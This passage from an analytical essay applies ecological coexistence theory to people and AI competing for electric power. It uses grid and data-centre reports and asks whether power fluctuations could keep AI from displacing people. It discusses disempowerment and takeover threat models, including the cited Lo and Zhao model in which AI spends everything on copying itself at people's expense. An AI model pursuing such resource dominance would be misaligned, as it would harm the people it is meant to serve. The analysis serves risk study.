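When AI is fragile, the R* values are reversed. AI needs a power level of 20 and people need 30, so AI wins if power is steady. If power alternates between 5 and 80, AI loses all its gains, while people grow slowly overall. People never grow as fast as AI in good times, but they persist because they decline far more slowly in bad times, like the rival in Yamamichi and Letten's simulation.

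When people are dominant, AI can recover only if power varies by less than about 22. People and a fragile AI can therefore coexist only if the AI makes power unreliable when it is dominant and people make power steady when they are dominant, which is the opposite of what thrifty people need.

### How data centres respond to scarce power

Data centres run much besides AI, but their behaviour is the best available guide to whether AI is fragile. They are well protected against brief disturbances. On 22 July 2026, many of them switched to backup power after a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia. According to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), this suddenly cut demand on the grid by about 3,000 megawatts.

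That was about 3 per cent of demand on PJM, the grid serving all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Owens (2026) writes in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that PJM reported no effect on reliability and that conditions returned to normal within minutes. Owens also lists four such events in Ireland, the largest removing 387 megawatts in May 2025. In each case the data centres protected themselves, leaving grid operators with surplus power to manage.

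Longer shortages are harder to withstand. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that the batteries in a typical data centre's backup system last only minutes. Generators can take over for as long as they have fuel, and operators can also reduce power use. In a field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, a cluster of 256 AI processors twice cut its power use by 25 per cent for three hours. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that every job finished within its service terms.

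Training can stop altogether and resume later. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that training systems save checkpoints of their state at intervals, so an operator can suspend a job without spoiling the result. Companies also have a growing commercial reason to build in this flexibility. Muthiah and Parmar (2026) write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that where power is scarce, new customers increasingly have to bring their own supply or be willing to adjust their demand.

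AI therefore does not look fragile over minutes and hours. The Phoenix trial doesn't show how AI would fare in a shortage lasting weeks, and it measured whether jobs finished on time, not how fast AI capacity grows at each level of power. Both pairs of growth curves are still guesses.

### When volatility cannot help

These defences can turn a fragile AI into a dominant one by the test in step one. Suppose backup power and planned pauses cut the fragile AI's loss at a power level of 5 from 12 per cent a year to 1 per cent. People lose 1.25 per cent at that level, so AI now does better in both lean and rich years. If AI does better at every power level that occurs, no pattern of fluctuation can help people recover.

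Thrifty people are also close to failing the test. If their AI rival's yearly losses fell from 3 per cent to 1.9 per cent, AI would outgrow people at every level of power. A modest improvement in hardware lifespan could reduce losses by that much.

The test compares growth at the same level of the resource, so intelligence alone does not determine the outcome. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still need more power than they do to maintain its numbers. Intelligence matters to the extent that it lets AI earn more from each unit of power and so pay prices that people cannot.

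### Would a dominant AI make power volatile?

Electricity does not reproduce, so AI cannot cause the kind of cycle that a predator causes in its prey. Cycles could still arise if companies built power stations too late and then built too many. More immediately, AI might affect volatility through its own demand and through the reserves it leaves for other users.

The power use of AI training can change sharply from one second to the next. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a Texas reliability official who compared data centres' demand to that of steel mills. Such brief swings would affect growth mainly by causing equipment to fail or the grid to collapse, and engineers are working to remove the swings. In simulations reported in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026), batteries and supercapacitors kept a data centre's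 demand mostly between 120 and 130 megawatts.

Thin reserves could cause longer shortages. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) quotes a finding by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, that data centres are the main reason PJM's demand is growing fast. NERC also projected that PJM's spare capacity in summer 2026 would be 26 per cent in normal conditions but only 3.8 per cent in extreme ones. As demand uses up the reserve, heatwaves that the grid once handled easily can cause shortages. But people also contribute to these swings, since demand in PJM is highest in summer.

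AI systems might also compete with one another in destabilizing ways. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied small groups of AI agents competing for a limited resource, as cars might compete for charging slots. When the resource was scarce, dangerous overloads were more likely when the agents used different AI models and when they could learn, although the risk fell when they formed "tribes". A national grid is far larger than the groups studied, but the result suggests that more capable AI will not automatically use a shared resource more smoothly.

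A stronger reason to doubt that a fragile AI would keep making power volatile is that the more it suffered from unreliable power, the more incentive it or its owners would have to make power reliable. Unlike a predator in the Armstrong–McGehee model, the owner of a data centre can foresee the crash it is about to cause. Companies have already begun to cooperate on this. According to *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026), Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched an alliance to promote data centres that adjust their demand to support the grid.

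Such efforts would help thrifty people, who need a steady supply when AI is dominant, but would remove people's only advantage over a fragile AI.

### How large a gap could fluctuations offset?

The fragile AI's growth curve can also show how violent the fluctuations would have to be. Its R* is 20. If power alternates between two levels and AI breaks even, people with a straight growth curve can invade once the average exceeds their own R*. The table shows the swings at which that happens:

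| People's R* as a multiple of AI's | Power must alternate between | Ratio of plenty to scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14.6 and 27.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 and 52 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.5 and 157 | 62 |
| 10 | 1 and 399 | about 400 |
| 100 | 0.1 and 4,000 | about 40,000 |

Power has to be about twice as plentiful in good times as in bad when people need only 5 per cent more power than AI, and 400 times as plentiful when they need ten times as much. No grid that people rely on could operate with 400-fold swings in supply.

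In the terms of step four, swings between 5 and 80 raise the upper limit of the coexistence window to 22.5 units of power. That covers a gap of 10 units, but not the gap of 180 units that people face if they need ten times as much power as AI.

The exact figures depend on AI's growth curve. Smaller swings would be enough if AI lost much more in shortages than it could gain from plenty, but no swings would be large enough if it gained in proportion to the power it received. The general pattern agrees with step five, where the realistic limit for predators was between 1.5 and 4 times the rival's R*, and with the California grassland, where fluctuations did little to offset a large average disadvantage.

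### Where the analogy breaks down

The test takes growth curves as given, but AI developers can change their systems' curves within a product cycle. They can store energy, sign long-term contracts, move work to places where power is cheap, or design hardware that tolerates interruptions. People can do some of this too, but they cannot redesign their need for food, water and warmth. Biological evolution can remove the differences between growth curves that relative nonlinearity depends on, and deliberate redesign could remove them much faster.

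Long-run averages also hide disasters. The fragile AI's human rivals grow by an average of 0.63 per cent a year. At that rate, a population that lost 99 per cent of its members would need more than 700 years to recover, and one that lost everyone could not recover at any average growth rate. AI is less exposed to this danger because a system that has shut down completely can be restarted from a saved copy, if someone or something remains to do it. A fluctuation large enough to defeat AI might therefore permanently harm only people.

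Laws and property rights also allocate electricity, in ways that no growth curve captures. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy authorized PJM to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators before it cut off ordinary customers. PJM nearly had to use this authority on the evening of 2 July. The order exempted generators at hospitals, emergency call centres and water treatment plants. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another federal emergency order followed in October.

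Rules like these can protect people even if AI would win an open competition for power, but they might not last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

Trade is a limited safeguard. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek says the theory of comparative advantage shows that people and AI could both gain from trade, but doesn't show that people could earn a living from it. People who own AI systems or the land they occupy would have another source of income, so the outcome also depends on who owns these assets.

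A positive invasion growth rate means only that a competitor increases when rare, so the human population could still be small, poor and powerless. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be wealthy but no longer direct the economy. Relative nonlinearity could at most prevent extinction, and would not give people back any say over what happens to them.

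### When differences in response could still matter

Fluctuations could matter if the gap were small. In the table above, moderate swings are enough to offset a gap of 5 per cent, so an AI that needed only slightly less power than people might not displace them. But AI is improving quickly, so a gap that small might not last long.

Interruptions to AI progress could extend this period. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology advances without interruption. But an interruption that merely slows AI has only an equalizing effect, so people would still eventually lose if the gap remained.

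The more promising case is an AI that depends on people. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes a governed mutualism between humans and AI. Lo and Zhao model the dependence directly. In their model, shocks such as a failure of shared infrastructure hit many AI systems at once, and people help restore the systems afterwards. AI systems can use some of their resources to serve people or use everything to copy themselves. Using everything for copying harms people as AI becomes more common.

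Lo and Zhao prove that AI that cannot restore itself cannot drive the human population to zero if people's ability to restore AI disappears as their numbers fall and the harm AI can do has an upper limit. As the population declines, each shock damages AI more, and the pressure on people eases. In one simulation, AI collapsed, people recovered, and AI then grew again. These dynamics resemble those of a predator and its prey more than those of two competitors.

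The result changes if AI can recover by itself. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same starting point and settings but different random shocks to AI. People flourished in the run where five shocks struck during the first human generation, and declined towards zero in the run where only one did. People came out ahead within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks. Early shocks can help people because they hold AI back while the human population grows and becomes more useful to AI. Lo and Zhao caution that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, since the quantities behind them are hard to estimate.

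Volatility helps people in these simulations, but not through relative nonlinearity, because no shared resource level determines the growth of both populations. The shocks hit AI directly and are equally likely whether AI is rare or common.

A power grid that only people can repair could provide the missing part. When people are common, they fix faults quickly and power stays steady. When AI is dominant and people are few, outages last longer, and a fragile AI loses more from them than people do. Each side, when common, would therefore shift the fluctuations in favour of the other, as the mechanism requires.

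This is the best case for relative nonlinearity between people and AI, and it requires four conditions to hold at once. Long outages must harm AI more than people, the gap in R* must be small enough for those outages to offset, no outage can be so severe that people do not survive it, and AI must remain unable to maintain the grid. Once machines could repair power lines and fuel power stations, AI could keep its supply steady without people, and the fluctuations that protected people would end.
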